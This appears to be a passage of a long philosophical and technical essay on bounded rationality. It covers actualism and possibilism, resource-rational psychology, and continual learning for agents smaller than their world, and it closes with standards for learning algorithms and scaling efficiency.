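The main objection to actualism is that people can escape duties by being unreliable. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Possibilism has a similar but milder problem. Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, but he will give it only if he reads Singer. Possibilism still permits him to play video games.

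Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think Procrastinate's duties depend on which options we compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) highlights their distinction between evaluating options and choosing which options to evaluate. If the options are accepting and declining, he ought to decline. If they are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and then write the review. He can't both decline and accept, and Jackson and Pargetter admit that this looks like a refutation of their view, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009).

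Jackson and Pargetter answer that he can still do everything he ought. He has a duty to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would have had no such duty. This preserves their principle that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought. But they have to deny that someone who ought to accept and write a review ought to accept it.

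Securitists take an intermediate position and ask what Procrastinate can bring about through his present intentions. If a firm resolution today would get the review written, his tendency to procrastinate doesn't count as a limit, and he should accept. If he would fail to write it whatever he intended today, his later behaviour counts as a fixed part of his circumstances, and he should decline. This applies Goldman's definition of ability, with the wanting taken to occur today.

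Securitism seems the best guide to what Procrastinate should do now. When he declines, his regret is 0 relative to what he can secure today, and 4 relative to what he could achieve if he also acted well later. The second figure still matters for assessing him. If he declines, he never gets the chance to leave the review unwritten, so critics have to fault the character that made declining the best choice.

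### Costs that fit any behaviour

Psychologists face a practical version of the triviality argument when they infer people's limits from behaviour. In the earlier example, someone starts 20 minutes from the truth, removes a tenth of the remaining error with each adjustment, and loses 10 points per minute of error. Whatever number of adjustments the person makes, some penalty per adjustment would make that number the best.

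| Adjustments made | Cost per adjustment that makes this number best |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 20 points |
| 5 | 11.8 to 13.1 points |
| 16 | 3.7 to 4.1 points |
| 30 | 0.85 to 0.94 points |

If someone stops after five adjustments, a researcher who is free to choose the cost can always conclude that five was best. The claim becomes testable if the researcher keeps the cost fixed and changes the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 20 points a minute, the same person should make 11 or 12 adjustments. If they still make five, either the assumed cost is wrong or they aren't following the best policy.

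Several commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths's article raise this problem. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers use a different kind of limit in each area, such as time for decisions and effort for language, which may lead to "just-so" stories. They propose treating every limit as a limit on the capacity to transmit information. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people really do have different kinds of limits, some of which restrict how much computation they can do with the information. But a narrow proposal is easier to refute, as the key-pressing experiment showed for policy complexity.

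Lewis and Howes object to the extra freedom that comes with adding a separate penalty for mental effort. Russell and Subramanian's definition doesn't need this penalty. Rahnev points out that the same behaviour can fit different explanations. For example, people often give too little weight to the probabilities they are told. They may be making the best decisions they can with a distorted sense of probability, or poor decisions with a less distorted one. He thinks claims about human rationality require models with no adjustable parameters, but few studies test such models.

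Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this criticism. They say that a heuristic counts as resource-rational only if it is optimal given people's actual limits. Ideally, researchers should measure those limits separately, for example with tests of memory or processing speed that people have good reason to do well on. If they can't, they should judge the model by how well it predicts results it was not designed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths deny that their method lets researchers assume any limit they like, but concede that uncertainty about people's limits can make its models hard to falsify in practice.

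Lieder and Griffiths' reply to one objection shows how hard this can be. Mandelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment with three boxes, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone and then all three together report that the single box feels heavier. The critics say no logical chain of reasoning could lead to this conclusion. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people might reach it by estimating volume and density separately, adjusting each estimate towards what they would normally expect, and multiplying the results.

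This can work. For example, if people judged the densities correctly but moved their estimate of the volume halfway towards that of two boxes, they would judge the single box to weigh 375 grams and the stack only 258. The model counters the critics' claim that no reasoning could produce the illusion. However, Lieder and Griffiths proposed these expectations to explain a result they already knew. A proper test would be to measure what people expect and use that to predict how the illusion changes with other boxes.

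Davis and Marcus mention drunk drivers, people who die taking selfies, and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths answer, correctly, that the best heuristic on average can still fail in particular situations. Davis and Marcus also argue that ordinary memory limits are not inevitable, because people can overcome them by practising memory tricks. Lieder and Griffiths agree, but suggest that human memory may be better suited to the problems our ancestors faced than to remembering a ten-digit passport number. That may be true, but the assumed environment then becomes another thing researchers can adjust to fit the data.

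Even a perfect independent measurement can show only whether a limit is real. Whether the limit should count also depends on whose decision we are judging and when they made it. A reaction test could confirm that the captain was impaired, but it could give the same result if he had been drinking. A memory test could show that the student had no trouble learning, and a questionnaire might show that she hated revising, but neither would settle whether her dislike should count. The computing bill shows how much time an agent bought, but not whether it should have bought more.

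### Whether limits change the standard

Even when a limit is real and nobody could have removed it in time, philosophers disagree about whether it changes what rationality requires or only excuses people for falling short. The person who thought there was a 40% chance that a certain 500-digit number was prime falls short of the usual ideal standard, which requires certainty about anything that follows from logic and arithmetic and so allows only 0 or 100%. Under a standard for limited thinkers, 40% may be a fully rational estimate.

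In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen argues that a standard of rationality can be correct even if no human can meet it. An invalid proof is still invalid if its author did his best. But a standard that everyone fails is of little use unless it also distinguishes better failures from worse ones, and Julia Staffel tries to draw that distinction in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, while another gives 60% and 80%. Each buys one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, at prices that match their probabilities. The first person loses 10 cents and the second loses 40 cents, whatever the weather. Staffel argues that thinkers who get closer to the ideal in the right way gain more of its benefits.

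In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal rationality as a project separate from the search for norms that most people can usually satisfy.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak starts from human limits. Checking 138 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take 2¹³⁸ lines. Even if a computer checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, the whole check would take longer than the age of the universe. Cherniak concludes that rational agents need to make only some of the inferences that their beliefs support.

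In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Thomas Icard begins with a standard for agents with limited computation and asks when approximately Bayesian agents would meet it. In *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), David Thorstad applies bounded rationality to inquiry and separates whether someone inquired rationally from whether the resulting belief is rational.

The best argument for a bounded standard is that people need a standard they can use before they decide. Someone deciding whether to test the 500-digit number is not helped by hearing that an ideal thinker would already know the answer, or by a promise to excuse them afterwards. Kiesewetter made a similar argument about Jill, the doctor.

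In another commentary, Matteo Colombo asks why anyone should accept resource rationality as a standard, since the usual arguments for maximising expected utility may not apply to limited agents. He also asks how far people can fall short of the best heuristic before they count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths reply to the first question that a resource-rational mind earns the most long-run utility that the agent's limits allow. This answer is reasonable, but its measure of success comes from the theory of ideal choice.

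Defenders of ideal standards must accept that everyone is irrational about most hard questions. They must also say that the person with the 500-digit number is irrational for not knowing whether it is prime, although Jill was not irrational for not knowing which drug was the cure, even if neither could have found out in time. And they need a separate account of what limited people should do, because the theory of the second best shows that imitating the ideal more closely can make things worse.

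Defenders of bounded standards must accept that a fully rational person can have inconsistent beliefs, if finding the inconsistency would take too long. Two people with the same evidence may rationally reach different conclusions because one can think faster, and a method may stop being rational when its user buys a better computer. Defenders also cannot give a single verdict on a person. If the student scores 45, she made the best use of what she knew on Friday, but she is 35 marks short of what she could have achieved on Monday.

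## Learners too small for their world

A limited learner with plenty of data usually ends up close to the best policy in its class and can then stop learning. But if every policy in the class works well in some situations and badly in others, the learner may do better by tracking, which means continually changing its policy to suit its present surroundings. Tracking is the obvious approach when the world changes, but *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that it can also be better in a stationary world, where the laws stay the same. On the paper's simplest case, the Black and White problem, tracking does better than any algorithm that converges on a single solution.

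The following example, with invented numbers, works on the same principle. A robot wanders through a building where half the rooms are white and half are black, and predicts the colour of each room before entering it. The rooms never change colour, and each step has a 5% chance of taking the robot to a room of the other colour. The robot can't tell where it is. All it can store is one number, w, its estimate of the probability that the next room is white. After each room it updates w by

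w ← w + α(o − w),

where o is 1 for a white room and 0 for a black one, and α is the step size. If the robot gives all the rooms it has seen equal weight, α shrinks towards 0 and w settles at ½, which is the best fixed estimate.

| Step size α | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Shrinks towards 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

With a step size of 1, the robot predicts the last colour it saw and is wrong 5% of the time. A robot that knew its position could learn each room's colour once and would never need to track.

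Tracking works here because the colour of one room is a good predictor of the colour of the next. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, calls this property temporal coherence. One example is a chess player's expectation of winning, which changes during a game but rarely from one moment to the next. If each step were equally likely to lead to either colour, copying the last colour would have an error of 0.5, twice that of the fixed estimate. Koop also tested an algorithm that adjusts its own step size. The algorithm found the best step size in both a coherent and an incoherent world, but the improvement was large only in the coherent one.

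Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage for tracking in a program that learned to play Go. A simple program can't evaluate all Go positions accurately, but it can adapt to those likely to arise from the current position.

### Average reward under a limit on computation

According to the big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes to Javed and Sutton, agents are often smaller than their environments by orders of magnitude. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn the problem of such agents into one of design. They look for the policy with the highest long-run average reward,

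r̄(π) = lim inf E[(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T] as T grows,

among policies that need no more than a fixed amount of computation per step. (The limit inferior covers cases where the average never settles, by taking the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) They leave the exact limit open, since an agent may run short of processor time, memory or communication between processors. They don't expect anyone to find the best policy exactly, but the objective gives designers a way to compare agents.

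Average reward over an endless life is a poor way to compare agents that can finish learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss and earns 1 for each head. A fast learner and a slow one both eventually find the better coin, so their long-run averages are the same. If someone replaces the coins from time to time, the fast learner has a higher average.

An agent with limited computation can't reread its whole history at every step, because the history keeps growing. It has to work from a summary, which Kumar and colleagues call the agent state, Uₜ. The agent computes each new state from the previous state, its last action and the latest observation. Anything the agent leaves out of the state is lost unless the environment supplies it again.

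### Missing information and misused information

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an agent predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Each bit differs from the last with a fixed probability p, which the agent isn't told. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. An agent that remembers everything will work out which it is, and will then be right 90% of the time if p is 0.1 and 70% of the time if p is 0.7, for an average of 80%.

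An agent with one bit of memory cannot store an estimate of p. In Kumar and colleagues' solution, the agent remembers the last bit and relies on the average value of p, here 0.4. Since a change is less likely than not, the agent always predicts that the bit will stay the same. It is right 90% of the time if p is 0.1 and 30% of the time if p is 0.7, an average of 60%.

To analyse such losses, they let the agent predict probabilities. Its log loss, measured here in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let P be the agent's prediction, P̃ the best prediction anyone could make from the agent's state, and P\* the best prediction from the whole history. With L for expected log loss, their first theorem divides the agent's error into two parts:

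L(P) − L(P\*) = [L(P̃) − L(P\*)] + [L(P) − L(P̃)].

The first bracket is the informational error, which comes from information the state lacks. The second is the inferential error, which comes from poor use of the information the state contains.

In the example, an agent that has learned p has an average loss of 0.675 bits. An agent that uses only the last bit does best by predicting a 40% chance of a change, which gives a loss of 0.971 bits. If this one-bit agent gives both outcomes 50%, its loss is 1 bit, with an informational error of 0.296 bits and an inferential error of 0.029 bits. Better reasoning could remove only the inferential error.

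Kumar and colleagues prove that the informational error equals I(Y; H | U), the information about the next outcome Y that is in the history H but not in the state U. The informational error is the uncertainty about Y given the state, minus the uncertainty about Y given the history. Because the agent computed its state from the history, someone who has the whole history learns nothing more about Y from the state. The uncertainty given the history therefore equals the uncertainty given both history and state, so the informational error is I(Y; H | U) by definition. In the example, the state lacks the value of p, and knowing it would reduce the uncertainty in each prediction by 0.296 bits.

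By a further theorem, a state can't reduce the prediction error by more bits than it contains. These results cover agents that predict without affecting what happens next. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the link from computation to memory is less rigorous than the theorems. An agent could store its entire history and read only a few random entries at each step, so a limit on computation restricts memory only because of how designers usually build agents.

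### Regret that more data cannot remove

In most theories of learning, an agent's average regret against someone who knows the truth falls towards zero as it sees more data. For the best unlimited predictor, Kumar and colleagues cite a bound on average regret of H(χ)/T, where H(χ) is the initial uncertainty about what is to be learned and T is the number of steps. Learning whether p is 0.1 or 0.7 takes one bit, so after 1,000 predictions the average regret is at most 0.001 bits. The one-bit agent's regret against someone who knows p never falls below 0.296 bits per prediction, though it may have no regret against other one-bit agents.

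The sequence is stationary because p never changes, but the agent's memory changes whenever the bit does. An observer who saw only the memory would probably think the agent was following a moving target. Kumar and colleagues conclude that whether an environment is changing depends partly on how one describes it. A complete description of the universe would make every environment stationary, but they cite an estimate that such a description could require up to 10¹²⁰ bits. With that figure, the bound gives no useful guarantee within any realistic time. An agent that can store only a tiny part of the description should keep the part that will be useful soon and replace it as the agent's situation changes.

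Under Abel and colleagues' definition of continual reinforcement learning, an agent has stopped learning if it settles on one of its base policies instead of switching among them, and a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never settle. Whether an agent counts as still learning therefore depends on which policies are in the base. If the robot's base policies are "always predict white" and "always predict black", it has to switch between them forever to copy the last colour. Adding "predict the last colour" to the base means that the same robot, behaving the same way, settled on a policy at the start.

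Abel and colleagues recognise that restricting the available policies can lead to endless learning, but they don't single out computation as the restriction. Their definition classifies problems, while Kumar and colleagues' objective ranks the agents that face a problem. Someone choosing between two robots needs the ranking, which doesn't depend on the choice of base.

### Tracking a drifting signal

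How fast an agent should track depends on the signal. Kumar and colleagues consider a hidden quantity θ, such as a temperature, that drifts while a thermometer gives noisy readings o:

θₜ₊₁ = 0.9θₜ + zₜ₊₁,

oₜ = θₜ + noise.

Temperatures are differences from the long-run average, so they tend to return to 0. The random drift z has a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 1. The agent stores a single estimate, μ, and predicts that the next reading will be 0.9μ. It then corrects this prediction by a fraction α of the error:

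μ ← 0.9μ + α(o − 0.9μ).

For example, if μ is 2, the agent predicts 1.8. If the reading is 2.8 and α is 0.35, the new estimate is 1.8 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.15, and the next prediction is about 1.94. The table gives the long-run errors calculated from these figures.

| Step size α | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 |
| 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0.6 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 2.06 |

Kumar and colleagues find that the best step size is about 0.35. A smaller step makes the learner adjust too slowly to the drift, while a larger one makes it adjust too much to noise. The remaining error is 1.53, of which 1 comes from unpredictable noise in the thermometer.

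With the best step size, this agent predicts as well as one that remembers every reading. It would have to keep tracking even with a larger memory, because the temperature keeps changing. The robot, by contrast, tracks only because its memory is too small to store a map.

To study the effect of a small memory, Kumar and colleagues take a closely related version of the problem and limit how precisely the agent can store its estimate. They treat the resulting rounding errors as random noise. Applied to the figures above, this approximation gives an error of 1.73 with one bit of memory, 1.58 with two and 1.54 with three. They prove that the best step size is the same for every memory size.

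An agent with a small memory loses information in two ways. It may overwrite something useful, which is called forgetting, or fail to take in something new, which is called implasticity. If the step size is low, raising it increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best step size is smaller when the signal drifts more slowly, because old readings stay relevant for longer.

### When forgetting does no harm

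Kumar and colleagues prove that the informational error of a predictor equals the sum of its losses from forgetting and implasticity. The sum includes only information that would have improved a later prediction and that later observations did not supply again. Forgetting something that will never matter again therefore adds nothing to the error. Even forgetting something that will matter can add little, as when a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language quickly relearns it for a year-long project.

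Researchers have usually judged continual learners by how well they still do on all their earlier tasks. To test judging them by average accuracy instead, Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels. One task came up every other time, and the rest appeared only once. One agent could store a million past examples for rehearsal, and another only 1,000. The agent with less storage quickly forgot the tasks that appeared only once, but the two agents had similar average accuracy.

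They then tested an agent that erased its network and stored examples after every task, so that it forgot even the recurring one. When tasks were short, it did worse than an agent that kept everything. When tasks were ten times as long, it did only slightly worse, because relearning took up a small part of each task. With a very small network, the agent that erased everything did better, because the other agent gradually lost its ability to learn.

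The experiment supports Kumar and colleagues' point about forgetting, but they designed the tasks to have almost nothing in common. Real tasks often share useful features, so forgetting an old one would probably do more harm.

How long information will last also affects what an agent should learn. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each toss that lands heads. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time, and coin 2 always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Someone replaces coin 2 with probability 0.001 before each toss. A toss of coin 2 that lands tails earns 0.8 less than coin 1 does on average, but finding a coin that always lands heads earns an extra 0.2 per toss for about 1,000 tosses, or about 200. The agent should therefore keep trying coin 2 from time to time. If the probability of replacement is 0.999, the result of one toss is almost no help in predicting the next, and the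 agent should always choose coin 1.

### An agent inside its own environment

All these results depend on limits that researchers impose. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits can be ad hoc. An agent's information capacity is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and a fixed limit rules out making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

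Lewandowski and colleagues instead make the agent part of its environment rather than a separate system, an idea they take from Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency. In their setup, the environment computes the agent. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can run any computer program, so a finite patch of the grid can be an agent. A patch of n cells has at most 2ⁿ states, while the grid is infinite, so the agent is smaller than its world however large n is, and nobody has to choose a limit.

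They also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, as in AIXI's prior. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

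Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits how high its interactivity can be. They also prove, for a version of interactivity that a learning agent can estimate, that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, had already proposed these two properties as requirements for simulated environments that test continual learning.

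The second result depends more on the agent's goal than on its being embedded in the world. A program in the Game of Life whose only task is to alternate between two outputs needs one bit of memory and has nothing left to learn once it can do so, even though the grid around it is infinite. An agent inside a world must be smaller than that world, but it can still be large enough for its task. Interactivity rules out such easy tasks because it rewards an agent for producing behaviour that it still has to learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues say their claim that interactivity measures the capacity for continual adaptation is speculative.

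No program can compute K in general, so their experiment used prediction errors instead. The agent observed only its own previous action. At each step, it planned ten actions and compared two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that continued to learn during the sequence. The agent's score was the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's, so to score well the agent had to keep finding behaviour that was new but learnable.

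Agents with deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained this adaptation. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave. Wider networks did slightly better, and deeper ones much better. Agents with ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, failed to produce any predictable pattern, and their scores collapsed. Adding layers to a linear network doesn't let it represent more functions, so the gain from depth probably came from how quickly the network could change.

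This is weak evidence that linear networks are better continual learners in general. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability in their training method could explain part of the difference. The predictor was linear in every case, which may also have favoured linear policies.

### Whether a larger agent would solve the problem

In the simplest examples, a larger agent does solve the problem. With a second bit of memory, the agent that predicts bits can record whether the last bit differed from the one before and predict that the same thing will happen again. This raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%, and enough further memory would bring it arbitrarily close to 80%. A robot that can store a map and locate itself on it can stop tracking. The agent with the thermometer gains almost nothing from a fourth bit and has to keep tracking however large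 it is.

Supporters of the big world hypothesis think most interesting problems are unlike these examples, because the world will always contain more useful detail than an agent can store. This is partly because the world contains other agents, whose memories and plans may be as complex as the agent's own. If everyone builds larger agents, each one also faces a more complicated world. Kumar and colleagues point out that language models have improved steadily over the whole range of affordable computation. We would expect this if the models still lacked room for useful information, but also if they were gradually approaching a complete model.

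*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. One of their arguments is that deep networks are biased towards simple functions that fit the data, which leaves fewer possible solutions as the networks get larger. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained in sufficiently varied simulations might work in the real world without further training, whereas under the big world hypothesis it will need to keep learning.

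The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. A network might represent the laws of traffic perfectly and still lack the position of the nearest car. It would need new information constantly, but it could store this in short-term memory while its parameters stayed fixed. Go programs have moved in this direction since 2007. AlphaZero has a much larger network than the early programs and keeps its parameters fixed during a game, but it still searches afresh from each position.

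The remaining disagreement is about whether the parameters themselves can ever stop changing, and neither hypothesis has enough evidence to settle this for agents in general. A designer may also be unable to use a network of the necessary size. A hearing aid, for example, runs on a tiny battery, so it may do better by adapting to the room its user is in, even if some enormous network could handle every kind of background noise.

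## What makes a learning algorithm good

The maker of a hearing aid has to choose one learning algorithm from many. The best choice depends on the standard used to judge the algorithms, and learning theorists use several.

| Standard | What a good algorithm does |
|---|---|
| Success in the limit | Its results approach the best possible as data accumulate, however long that takes |
| Finite-sample guarantee | After a stated number of examples, its error probably exceeds that of the best rule in its class by no more than a stated amount |
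| Vanishing regret | Its average regret per step goes to zero in every environment of a stated class |
| Bayes-optimality | It has the highest expected reward under a stated prior |
| Least shortfall | It comes as close as possible to the best algorithm with the same data and computation |

The last standard is relative optimality applied to learning algorithms.

### A lucky guess, a late start and two buttons

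An algorithm that learns nothing can look perfect in a single environment, as O'Donoghue and colleagues pointed out. If a programmer guesses the right answers to a task and writes them into a program, the program has no shortfall on that task. It is also Bayes-optimal under a prior that is certain of those answers. Testing the program on many tasks with different answers solves this problem. Finite-sample guarantees and vanishing regret already require an algorithm to succeed with every rule or environment in the class.

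The programmer may also have known the answers instead of guessing them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, therefore compares systems only after fixing how much information about a task each may receive. In one example, a procedure tests strings of bits one at a time until it finds the only string that a checking program accepts. Finding a 20-bit string can take about a million tests, but it takes at most 32 if someone supplies the first 15 bits, and one if they supply all 20.

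A learner that guesses at random for the first 10³⁰ examples and only then starts to use its data still succeeds in the limit. Its average regret also vanishes, because 10³⁰ steps are a negligible part of an infinite run. A finite-sample guarantee excludes this learner if the stated number of examples is realistic, but it allows one that needs 100 examples and 10³⁰ years of computing. Bayes-optimality doesn't limit computation either, as AIXI illustrates. Both learners have a large shortfall, because simple algorithms do better with the same data and time.

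The third case is the two-button choice from the discussion of self-optimizing policies, where one button gives a reward of 1 forever and the other ends all reward. If the agent presses left with probability p, its expected regret per step is 1 − p when left is the good button and p when right is the good button. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and no learner has vanishing regret in both versions. Finite-sample guarantees do not apply, because they assume that examples keep arriving whatever the learner does.

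An agent that thinks the left button has a 60% chance of being the good one is Bayes-optimal if it presses left. No algorithm with the same information has a higher expected reward, so the agent's shortfall is zero, even though it has a 40% chance of never earning anything.

Least shortfall gives the most sensible result in all three cases, provided the shortfall is averaged over many tasks. The average requires weights on the tasks, so this standard also depends on a prior.

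### When data replace computation

The best algorithm can change completely with the budget. Suppose each example is a row of 1,000 random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in ten fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule is called parity. The learner has to find the ten positions. Finding only nine doesn't help predict the label, because the tenth bit can still flip it.

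There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions. A wrong choice gives the right label half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 100 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits all the labels is about 1 in 5 million. The data are therefore sufficient to identify the right choice, but a program that checked a billion choices per second would take about 8 million years to check them all.

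With about 1,000 examples there is a much faster method. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is one of the ten and 0 if it is not. An example with bits x₁, x₂, … and label y then gives the equation

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀s₁₀₀₀ = y (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time, solves 1,000 independent equations like this in roughly 1,000³ = 10⁹ steps. That is about a second on the same computer. A learner needs about 1,002 random examples, on average, to get 1,000 independent equations. Ten times as much data thus cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. With only 100 examples, however, elimination is useless, because at least 2⁹⁰⁰ solutions fit the equations.

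A program can learn from a small sample faster than by checking every choice of ten positions. It can split the ten positions into two sets of five, and there are only about 8 × 10¹² sets of five. It works out the parity of each set on 80 examples and stores the results. It then finds pairs of sets whose parities add up to the right label on all 80 examples, and checks each pair on a few more. If we count one step per set, this takes about 2.3 hours instead of 8 million years, but needs about 80 terabytes of memory.

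Wrong labels change the ranking again. Elimination adds equations together, so a single wrong label usually ruins the answer. If 1% of labels are wrong, only about one in 23,000 batches of 1,000 examples has no errors. The split search needs only 80 correct labels, and about 45% of batches of that size have no errors. The table shows how long each method takes on average if it is rerun on new batches until one has no errors.

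| Wrong labels | Gaussian elimination | Split search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 second | 2.3 hours |
| 1% | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 10% | 10³⁸ years | 1.2 years |

At 1%, elimination also uses about 23 million examples, while the split search uses about 180, plus a few more for checking. There may be better methods than any of these, so comparing an algorithm with the best known method gives only a lower bound on how far it falls short of the best possible one.

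### Why a poor optimiser can learn better

These searches either find the answer or fail, but most learning programs improve a rule gradually and can stop at any point. Dividing a learner's shortfall into approximation error and estimation error assumes that the program finds the best fit to its data. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analysed what happens when it finds only an approximate fit. Let f̂ be the rule in the class that fits the data best and f̃ the rule that the program has when it stops. The total shortfall is then

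L(f̃) − L(f⋆) = approximation error + estimation error + [L(f̃) − L(f̂)].

The bracketed term is the optimisation error. It can be negative, because a rule that fits the data slightly less well sometimes predicts new cases better.

*Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) explains that Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem large-scale if the learner runs out of time before it runs out of examples. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that, to optimise more accurately in the limited time, the learner may have to use fewer examples, which can increase the estimation error, or a simpler class of rules, which can increase the approximation error.

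Suppose two learners use the same class of rules and can each process a million examples in total, counting repeats. The careful learner goes through its whole data set repeatedly. Its estimation error is 100/n for n examples, and its optimisation error starts at 1 and halves with each pass. The hasty learner processes each example once, adjusting its rule each time, and its two errors add up to 400/n. Either learner may ignore some of the available examples.

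| Examples available | Careful learner's error | Hasty learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |

Given a million examples, the careful learner does best by going through about 77,000 of them 13 times. It fits these almost perfectly but does not use the rest. The hasty learner never fits a data set as closely, but it has lower error when there are more than about 280,000 examples.

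The numbers are invented, but the hasty learner resembles stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a rule after each example or small batch. Developers train most neural networks with some version of it. Bottou and Bousquet note that such algorithms predict new cases very well despite being very poor optimisers. Bottou told Meta AI (2018) that their paper explains why this "deceptively simple" method, which Robbins proposed in 1951, does so well on large problems.

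### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The developer of a language model makes a similar choice. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing the budget in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, which increases parameters and text in the same proportion. With 100 times the computation, a developer would use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which is more text than under Kaplan's rule.

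In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite later research that traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models and to not counting some of their parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but that the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 training budgets. A developer who had compared the rules only on small models would have had little reason to switch. The Chinchilla rule is also optimal only for training. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained on more text, because each answer then takes less computation.

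Gundlach and colleagues studied how much such gains generally depend on scale. If an old algorithm needs computation C to reach a certain accuracy and a new one needs C/f, the efficiency gain is f. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and found that most had less than doubled its efficiency. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together made the model only 7.9 times more efficient.

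They then trained models of different sizes to compare Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gave a 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets. At 2023 budgets, switching to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain even under Kaplan's rule, and all the changes together gave a 3,360-fold gain. For a developer with a very small budget, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

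The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is better evidence than the larger figures, which are extrapolated. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2023, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the extrapolated figures. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that LSTMs might improve more with scale if someone found better settings for them. Researchers long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam, a popular variant, at training Transformers, until a study with better settings found only a small gap.

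The Transformer was ahead throughout these experiments, so scale changed only the size of its lead. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may do worse than others at small scale and better at large scale. A laboratory that tests new ideas only on small models would reject such algorithms.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as budgets increase, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2, so there is no progress by that measure.

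*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what this means for forecasts. Economists usually treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Doubling T raises it to 100, but doubling A has no effect. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because computing budgets were growing. If so, the historical pattern is weaker evidence of what they could have achieved with fixed budgets.

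### Learning in a computationally bounded world

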